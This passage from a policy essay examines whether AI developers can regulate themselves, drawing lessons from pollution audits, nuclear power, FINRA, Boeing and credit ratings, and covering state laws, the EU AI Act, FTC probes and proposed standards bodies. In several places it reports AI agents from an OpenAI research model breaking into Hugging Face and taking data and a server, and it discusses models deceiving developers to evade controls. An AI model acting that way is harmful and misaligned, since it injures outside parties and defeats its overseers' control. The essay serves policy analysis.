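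At the factories under the old rules, the auditors' figures were often false. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for airborne dust, but the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of factories at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the engineers found 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as legal.

Under the new rules, false reports of this kind fell by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more honestly at the factories under the new rules. This is probably the most important result, because it means the improvement came from no longer rewarding auditors for lying, not from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

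Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the drop was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the result. When the researchers limited the influence of extreme readings, the drop shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the cuts in pollution came mainly from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from the board. It threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest audits led factories to clean up when the board was likely to punish them.

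The four changes came as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, though, which suggests that the bonus helped on its own. The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the engineers who did the rechecks might have started taking bribes too. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate a cost of about $1,300 per factory and a benefit of $7,300.

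### Where the comparisons with AI hold

The judgements about shared reputation and measurability below are rough, and the AI row describes the United States in late 2026.

| Case | Number of firms | Shared reputation | Measurable safety | Penalties | Public backstop | Who pays the auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power (INPO) | 26 utilities around 2010 | Very strong | Fairly good | Bad grades, higher premiums, pressure on executives | NRC, which can shut a plant | All utilities, through INPO |
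| Stockbroking (FINRA) | 4,895 in 2008 | Moderate | Good for trades, poor for hidden fraud | Fines, suspensions, bans | SEC | All firms, through fees |
| Aviation (Boeing) | One main US maker of airliners | Moderate | Good in service, harder before it | Refusal of a certificate, grounding, prosecution | FAA | Boeing pays its own checkers |
| Credit ratings before 2008 | Three main agencies | Weak | Good, but only years later | Very few | SEC, with little power until 2007 | The issuer |
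| Gujarat audits, new rules | 473 factories | Weak | Good | Fines, closure, loss of power | Pollution Control Board | A central fund |
| AI developers | A handful of leaders | Partial | Good for some abilities, poor for misalignment | Bad publicity, small state fines | Some state laws, but no federal licence | Varies, but the developer chooses the assessor |

Nuclear power looks like the best model for AI self-regulation in several ways. Both industries have few leading companies, very specialised experts and a small chance of a catastrophe. AI chief executives could meet once a year to compare grades, and an executive might well be embarrassed by a low grade in front of Amodei, Altman and Hassabis.

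But the utilities had less to lose by helping each other than AI developers do. Many utilities sold electricity in separate regions, so they did not lose customers when they helped a neighbour improve its reactor. AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers. The Deepwater Horizon commission expected a similar problem with oil companies, which might not want a rival's engineers to see their technology. It still recommended a body like INPO for the oil industry, but only as a supplement to government regulation.

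AI developers are also less afraid that one company's accident will hurt them all. A utility could reasonably expect an accident as bad as Three Mile Island to turn the public against every reactor, but the AI accidents of 2026 did not even put off investors.

Nuclear safety also saves the owner money. A reactor that shuts down unexpectedly loses money immediately, but an AI model that can hack or deceive may still sell well. INPO's inspectors can count shutdowns and measure radiation exposure, while AI assessors have no agreed way to grade misalignment. An AI company with a bad grade could therefore dispute the method, and its rivals might privately agree with it.

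Unlike INPO, FINRA has compulsory membership. If an AI body had the same rule, a careful company would not have to worry that its least careful rival might stay out. People have drawn up plans for such a body, but its authority could be too narrow. FINRA failed to catch the Madoff and Stanford frauds partly because its authority was limited, or it believed it was. An AI body with authority only over models on sale would similarly miss the ones that companies use internally, including the kind that broke into Hugging Face.

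Thomas argues that oversight would be easier for a body with perhaps a dozen members, because Madoff could hide among thousands of brokers. Boeing gives good reason to doubt this, since the FAA had only one big airliner manufacturer to watch and still missed the flaw in the 737 MAX. Having few companies makes it easier to know whom to inspect but harder to punish any of them. FINRA can expel 21 firms a year with little public notice, whereas expelling OpenAI would affect hundreds of millions of users and a large part of the stock market.

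Boeing's testing of its aircraft is the closest match for how AI companies test their models today. In both cases, the company's own staff do most of the technical work, under pressure to meet a release date and with a commercial interest in the result. AI developers have even more freedom than Boeing had, because no federal agency has to certify their models. Aviation engineers had decades of crash investigations to learn from, while AI companies have only begun to investigate their accidents.

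Credit ratings are the usual warning about letting companies pay their own auditors. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* calls them the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators. For now the comparison is a little unfair to the assessors. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI, and METR has criticised Anthropic in public. More importantly, an AI company does not yet need a good report to sell its model, so it has no strong reason to look for a lenient assessor.

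That would change if a law or large customers required a favourable audit. A good report would then be worth billions of dollars to a developer, much as a triple-A rating was to a bank. Gujarat had compulsory audits, licensed auditors and a regulator willing to cut off a factory's power, but the auditors still made up their figures because the factories chose and paid them. Compulsory AI audits could fail in the same way if developers chose their own auditors.

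Parts of the Gujarat rules would be fairly easy to copy. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a second assessor could repeat a random sample of the first one's tests. Repeating tests should work well for questions with a checkable answer, such as how often a filter fails or whether a model can exploit a known flaw. Random assignment would be harder, because few organisations can do the work and some know particular companies much better than others do.

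The accuracy bonus would be the hardest part to copy. The engineers in Gujarat could take another sample from the same pipe and compare the numbers, but if two assessors disagree about whether a model is hiding its intentions, no existing measurement would show which one is right.

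## How law and outside enforcement change self-regulation

Pollution in Gujarat fell most at the factories that the regulator was likely to punish. AI developers in the United States have no regulator like that, but officials have begun to attach penalties to rules that the companies wrote themselves. Officials can do this without knowing how to design a good safety test, because they can punish a company simply for skipping a test it promised to run.

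### State laws that make a framework binding

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a safety framework and follow it. The law requires the framework to cover certain subjects, such as testing for catastrophic risks, protecting model weights and managing the risks of using a model internally, but lets the company choose its own thresholds and safeguards.

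Before California's SB 53, a company that ignored its own framework risked little more than embarrassment. Now the state's attorney general can sue a company that breaks its framework or makes a misleading statement about following it.

The law also gives the state some information that the public never had. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat, according to *SB 53 APCP analysis* (2025), written for a committee of the California Assembly. The law protects employees who report certain risks. Large developers also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. These summaries are confidential and based on the company's own assessment, but they cover models that no customer can test.

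SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Most of its categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. A catastrophe means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage. The agents that broke into Hugging Face took private data and control of a server, but apparently injured nobody. Another category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that the break-in qualified or that it didn't.

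A law that requires developers to keep their own promises can reward vague ones. Suppose one developer promises six weeks of testing before each release and does five, while another promises nothing specific and does one week. Only the first has broken the law, although it tested its model for longer. A company can also change a promise it finds inconvenient, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

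In an early example of the problem, the Midas Project argued that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 without safeguards that the company's framework appeared to require. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. Under SB 53, that reply to critics is now also a legal defence, and possibly a good one, since a judge may hesitate to fine a company for breaking an unclear rule. No fine over the release is publicly known.

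New York's RAISE Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. The legislature first passed a stronger bill, which would have set fines of up to $30 million and banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped the ban and cut the maximum fine to $3 million.

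Both laws could still be overturned. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress could override them. Anthropic's position shows why a developer might support both a state law and a federal replacement. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) records that the company opposed federal efforts to override state laws, but wrote when it endorsed SB 53 that frontier safety was "best addressed at the federal level". The Institute treats this as a change of position, but the two views are compatible if Anthropic wants to keep the state laws only until Congress passes something as good.

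### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's AI Act covers more companies than the state laws and has much larger penalties.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations |
| Companies with the main duties | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million | Any size, if they put such a model on the EU market |
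| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |

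At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is about $67 billion a year, so the highest EU fine would be about $2 billion. That is 2,000 times California's maximum penalty for one violation, but only 11 days of revenue. The European Commission can also demand documents, test a model itself and, if necessary, restrict or withdraw it from the EU market. It has had these enforcement powers for only four months, so nobody knows how readily it will use them.

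The EU AI Act describes developers' duties in general terms, and a code of practice published in July 2025 fills in the details. Signing the code is voluntary, but following it is an accepted way for a company to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it must show that it complies in another way.

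According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), signatories must base their "go/no-go decisions" about developing, releasing and using a model on whether its risks are acceptable. They must also assign responsibility for those risks at every level of the company. Each company still defines what it considers acceptable, much as under the Seoul pledge. Unlike under that pledge, the Commission's AI Office can ask the company to justify its definition and fine it if the definition breaks the Act.

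AI companies had a part in writing the code. Independent experts drafted it with comments from about a thousand participants, and the companies had separate workshops with the experts. Private standards bodies will write the more detailed technical standards, and Thomas says their members come mostly from industry. He takes this as evidence that even the most ambitious direct regulation relies on companies' expertise. Companies that failed to stop a law can also try to weaken it while the code and standards are being written.

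So far the law seems to have improved what companies write more than what they do. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the fuller frameworks companies published as deadlines approached still had "weak teeth". Some lacked independent audits, or did not make clear who had the authority to decide. It is also doubtful whether the Act covers internal models, because its duties depend on a company putting a model on the market. OpenAI never planned to sell the research model responsible for most of the Hugging Face attack.

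### Consumer protection law and the FTC

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without a new AI law. If a company tells customers that it tests every model for a particular danger but does not, the FTC can treat the claim as deceptive. A voluntary commitment can therefore become enforceable once a company uses it to win customers' trust.

CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in mid-October 2026 that it had subpoenaed the two companies over possible consumer protection violations. The investigation began that summer, and the FTC reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

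Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic said the investigation could impose significant costs and change how it designs its models. No charges are publicly known.

The FTC can ask a court to enforce its subpoenas even if it never brings charges. Outside assessors lack that power. METR, for example, needs Anthropic's permission to see the company's internal documents.

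The FTC's power to punish is weaker than its power to investigate. It usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It must first obtain an order against the company, and can then seek more than $50,000 for each violation of that order. In 2012, Facebook settled charges that it had broken its privacy promises. Seven years later, it paid $5 billion for violating the resulting order.

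Consumer law is also poorly suited to enforcing some AI promises. The FTC normally has to show that a misleading claim would matter to consumers, and few people choose a chatbot because of a threshold in a safety framework. Hugging Face was not relying on any promise from OpenAI when the agents attacked it. The FTC could call the conduct unfair instead, but it would have to show that the conduct caused consumers substantial injury they could not reasonably avoid, and that its benefits did not outweigh the injury. As with SB 53, a company can also reduce its legal risk by promising less.

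### California's suit against OpenAI

A lawsuit can target a company that has made no promises. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The *Los Angeles Times* reported the suit in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. The case is less than three weeks old, so the court has not yet tested the allegation.

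OpenAI's internal records are important because they can help show whether the attack was "foreseeable". They include emails from two employees warning executives about poor monitoring months before the attack. A court can order a company to hand over such emails and make executives answer questions under oath.

If California wins, other developers will have a good reason to monitor their tests, since a break-in could be expensive for them too. They would learn less from a settlement, especially if OpenAI admitted nothing and the evidence stayed private.

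Liability makes companies pay for harm to strangers, which they tend to neglect when they write their own rules. But it works best when someone can trace the damage to a company and the company can afford to pay for it. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion takes a risk that could do $4 trillion of damage. Even if it lost every lawsuit, it could pay for only about a quarter of the damage, so its owners would have too little reason to avoid the risk. Thomas makes this argument about catastrophes and adds that the harm may be irreversible by the time a court works out what went wrong.

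Compulsory insurance might help, because insurers would charge reckless companies more. Thomas doubts that it would be enough. Private nuclear insurers together offer policies of only $500 million, and the government has to provide further cover. By comparison, a single commercial aircraft is insured for $750 million to $2 billion. Insurers have reduced cybersecurity losses in recent years, mostly by making customers adopt well-known precautions such as installing software updates promptly, but nobody has a list of such precautions for a new AI danger yet.

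### Federal review without published rules

A review before release could prevent harm instead of compensating for it, but the federal government's review is voluntary. In May 2026, David Sacks persuaded Trump in a single phone call to cancel the signing of an AI executive order on the day of the ceremony, according to a Politico report cited in *Meta扎克伯格曾私下致电特朗普* (张). An order in June then set up the voluntary review, which covers advanced models. *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026) describes a pattern in which proposals for binding review became voluntary after contact with industry.

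On 4 August, White House officials discussed the framework for these reviews with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported that there was no plan to publish the details.

The government has a sensible reason to keep its hacking tests secret, because publishing them would help attackers and companies that wanted to train a model to pass. That reason doesn't apply to how long the review lasts, which official decides, or what happens after a bad result. If those details are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a model passed or the company released it anyway.

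Secrecy also leaves companies open to political pressure. A developer that had fallen out with the president, as Anthropic did in February, would want published rules so it could check that officials held it to the same standard as its rivals.

Officials have influenced model releases without any formal power. *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (Axios, 2026) described their interventions over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and then over GPT-5.6, as "improvised regulation". Such regulation can be fast, but it depends on who is in office. In July, the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal centre for testing AI, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*), leaving it without a permanent head.

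Britain has a more settled testing body in AISI, but *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, found many of the same gaps in the law. The ten it identified include the lack of independent verification of safety claims, controls on internal use, statutory powers to access models and a power to stop. A government tester that needs the company's consent is in much the same position as METR, because the company can refuse however good the tester's staff are.

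### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On 14 July 2026, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a body modelled on FINRA that could eventually say no to the companies. The industry would provide most of the money, the federal government would oversee it, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

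The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model. At first, developers would volunteer these models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them to be released in the United States. The body would update the tests perhaps every quarter and in time write its own secret ones, so that companies could not train their models on the questions. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger was serious enough.

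The proposal moves from voluntary testing to a legal requirement, which would solve the problem of rivals that stay out, but it has some gaps. "Up to 30 days" sets no minimum, so a developer could submit a model the day before its launch. The review takes place just before release, which would be too late if a model did damage during training or internal use. Nobody has said who would decide whether the tests were reliable enough to become compulsory, and companies that dislike them could argue for years that they were not.

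By 17 July the White House was reviewing a similar plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, according to a Bloomberg report cited by the Council on Foreign Relations. In mid-August officials described the plan to Trump and to several large AI companies.

Mark Zuckerberg then raised objections in a phone call with Trump. The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026) reports that Trump made the call, and that Zuckerberg did not ask him to scrap the plan but wanted its appointees to share Trump's light-touch approach. Hassabis was proposing a review of up to 30 days. In an essay that month, Zuckerberg had warned that delaying models by even a month would put America's lead over China at significant risk.

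Sacks opposed the plan more openly. 张 reports that he compared it to a vehicle licensing office, with models waiting in line, and preferred voluntary ratings like those the film industry gives its own films. He argued that film ratings had kept the government from intervening more heavily. That may be true, but it gives the studios a better reason to support ratings than it gives the public. Film ratings help parents protect the people at risk, who are the children watching. A rating on an AI model would do nothing for a company like Hugging Face, which was never a customer of the model that attacked it.

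The draft order failed to win enough support inside the administration, and the White House had in effect shelved it before the end of the summer, according to 新浪网's *谷歌、OpenAI、Anthropic据称拟共建“前沿AI标准局* (2026). The failure cannot be blamed on Zuckerberg alone, because White House officials were already divided and AI companies had not agreed on what they wanted. The accounts of his call also rely on anonymous sources. He still got an outcome closer to his views. The Joint Commitment, which Gold (2026) traces partly to him in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, created no regulator.

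Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had been meeting as a working group since July. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that they had decided to go ahead without federal backing after it fell through. They tentatively named their organisation the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. 新浪网 reports that they had approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser until June, about becoming its chief executive.

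According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), the Authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. Common rules for incident reports would let outsiders compare companies, and certification could screen out auditors who are incompetent or not independent. But nobody has said what would happen to a member that broke the rules.

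This may be hard to fix without a law. The Authority could expel a member, but an expelled developer could still sell its models. If the three founders agreed to keep a rival's unsafe model off the market, they would risk breaking competition law. FINRA can end a stockbroker's career only because it has the backing of Congress and the SEC. The planned Authority would have FINRA's functions but not that backing, so it would be closer to INPO or Responsible Care.

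The founders hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As far as is publicly known, it had not opened by early December. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* still offered "a starting point" for shared safety standards, so the companies had probably not settled the hardest parts.

### Designs with the government behind them

Mark Thomas's plan would give self-regulation the power it lacks through an act of Congress. The law would create a new supervising agency and require every developer above certain thresholds to join a self-regulatory organisation. The thresholds might depend on computing power, revenue or research spending. Thomas would make the Frontier Model Forum that organisation, so xAI, which has stayed out of it, would have to join.

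Each member would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by the agency. Safety staff on loan from the companies would help write the technical rules, which might include a minimum testing period or a minimum share of revenue to spend on safety. Small updates to tests would take effect immediately, while larger changes would go through public comment and need the agency's approval within months.

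Thomas gives the example of a model that scores above a threshold for biological risk. Its developer would have to run more tests and submit the results, and poor results could block the release. If the developer released the model anyway, the organisation could fine the developer and suspend the model. If the organisation did nothing, the agency could go to court itself. Having a second enforcer is the most valuable part of the plan, because the industry's own inspectors may not want to punish a powerful member.

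| Design | Who must join | Government supervision | Consequence of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-style ratings | Nobody | None | A poor rating, or none |
| Standards Authority, as reported | Nobody | None | Not set out |
| Hassabis's standards body | Nobody at first, later every developer releasing a frontier model in the US | Federal oversight | Eventually, no US release |
| Thomas's supervised body | Every developer above the legal thresholds | A new agency that can overrule it | Fines, suspension of the model or a ban |

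Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, set out five questions that the July proposals had left open. They think the choice of a FINRA-style body was never the hard part. Nguyen was a senior AI official at the National Security Agency, and Tabassi was one at the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

The first problem is independence. FINRA's rules require public governors to outnumber industry governors, but the public governors may acquire interests of their own over time, which the article calls "composition drift". The second problem is national security. A finding that a model can break into a widely used operating system is useful to attackers, and a body with early access to every company's models would be an obvious target for spies. But if the body classified its findings, the public could not check them.

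The other three questions are whether foreign governments and the American public would accept the body's verdicts, whether skilled people would work for it and companies would have to give it access to their models, and whether anyone can measure safety well enough. Even a sound test result can go out of date because companies keep changing their models after release, so a body that certified a model only once would soon be vouching for a different model.

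Nguyen and colleagues want to separate three functions from the start to protect the body's independence. One organisation would define what "safe" and "tested" mean, without money from AI companies. Industry would pay for shared testing equipment and software, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering group that runs common AI benchmarks. The evaluations would be separate from both.

This division makes financial sense because writing a definition costs little compared with testing the largest models. Public or charitable money could probably cover the writing, and the companies would still pay for the tests. The division conflicts with Thomas's plan, in which company staff help to write the rules. He worries most that rules written by outsiders wouldn't fit the technology, while Nguyen and colleagues worry that insiders would write rules that suit their employers. The history of credit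 ratings and Boeing gives more support to the worry about insiders, at least for deciding what counts as a pass. Insiders could still advise on how to run the tests.

### Capture, newcomers and acceptance abroad

One of critics' three main objections to an industry-run body is that its members would capture it. Thomas replies that any form of regulation can be captured, and that technology companies already influence AI policy through private lobbying. Zuckerberg's call to Trump, which became known only through anonymous officials, is a good example. He adds that a formal body would at least make companies argue in public, with the government taking part. But it would not stop such calls, because companies could lobby the supervising agency and the president as well as sitting on the board.

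A second objection is that the leading companies would write rules to keep out smaller ones. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him asking "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". Gomez competes with these laboratories, so he also has an interest in how the rules are written.

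Hassabis would exempt start-ups and universities whose models fall below the frontier. Thomas adds that a frontier model already costs billions of dollars in computing power, so the cost of compliance would make little difference to anyone able to build one. This is a good answer on cost, but a rule can favour one kind of company without being expensive. For example, a requirement to be able to withdraw a dangerous model would be easy for OpenAI to meet and impossible for a company that publishes its weights. Such a rule might be justified, but the three companies planning the Authority should not be the only ones to decide, because they mostly sell access to private models.

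The third objection is that other countries would not accept an American body funded by American companies. Nguyen and colleagues expect reluctance in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo, and ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* doubts that China would pay attention. Stan reports that 21 governments and the EU called in September for international supervision of frontier AI, which suggests that many countries want a say.

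Hassabis presents the American body as a starting point for international standards. He would also apply its tests to any frontier model released in the United States, wherever its developer was based. A Chinese company that wanted American customers would have to pass them, even if its government rejected the body's authority. Exclusion from the American market would put little pressure on a developer that gave its model away, since Americans could download the weights from a server abroad.

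Thomas argued in April 2026 that a supervised body is politically possible because companies would get uniform national rules and a part in writing them, and safety campaigners would get enforceable rules. The failure of the White House's draft order that summer counts against his argument, although he was proposing an act of Congress, which would need a different coalition. Such an act would also have to settle what happens to the state laws, and companies would gain most from a version that replaced them before the new body had any working tests.
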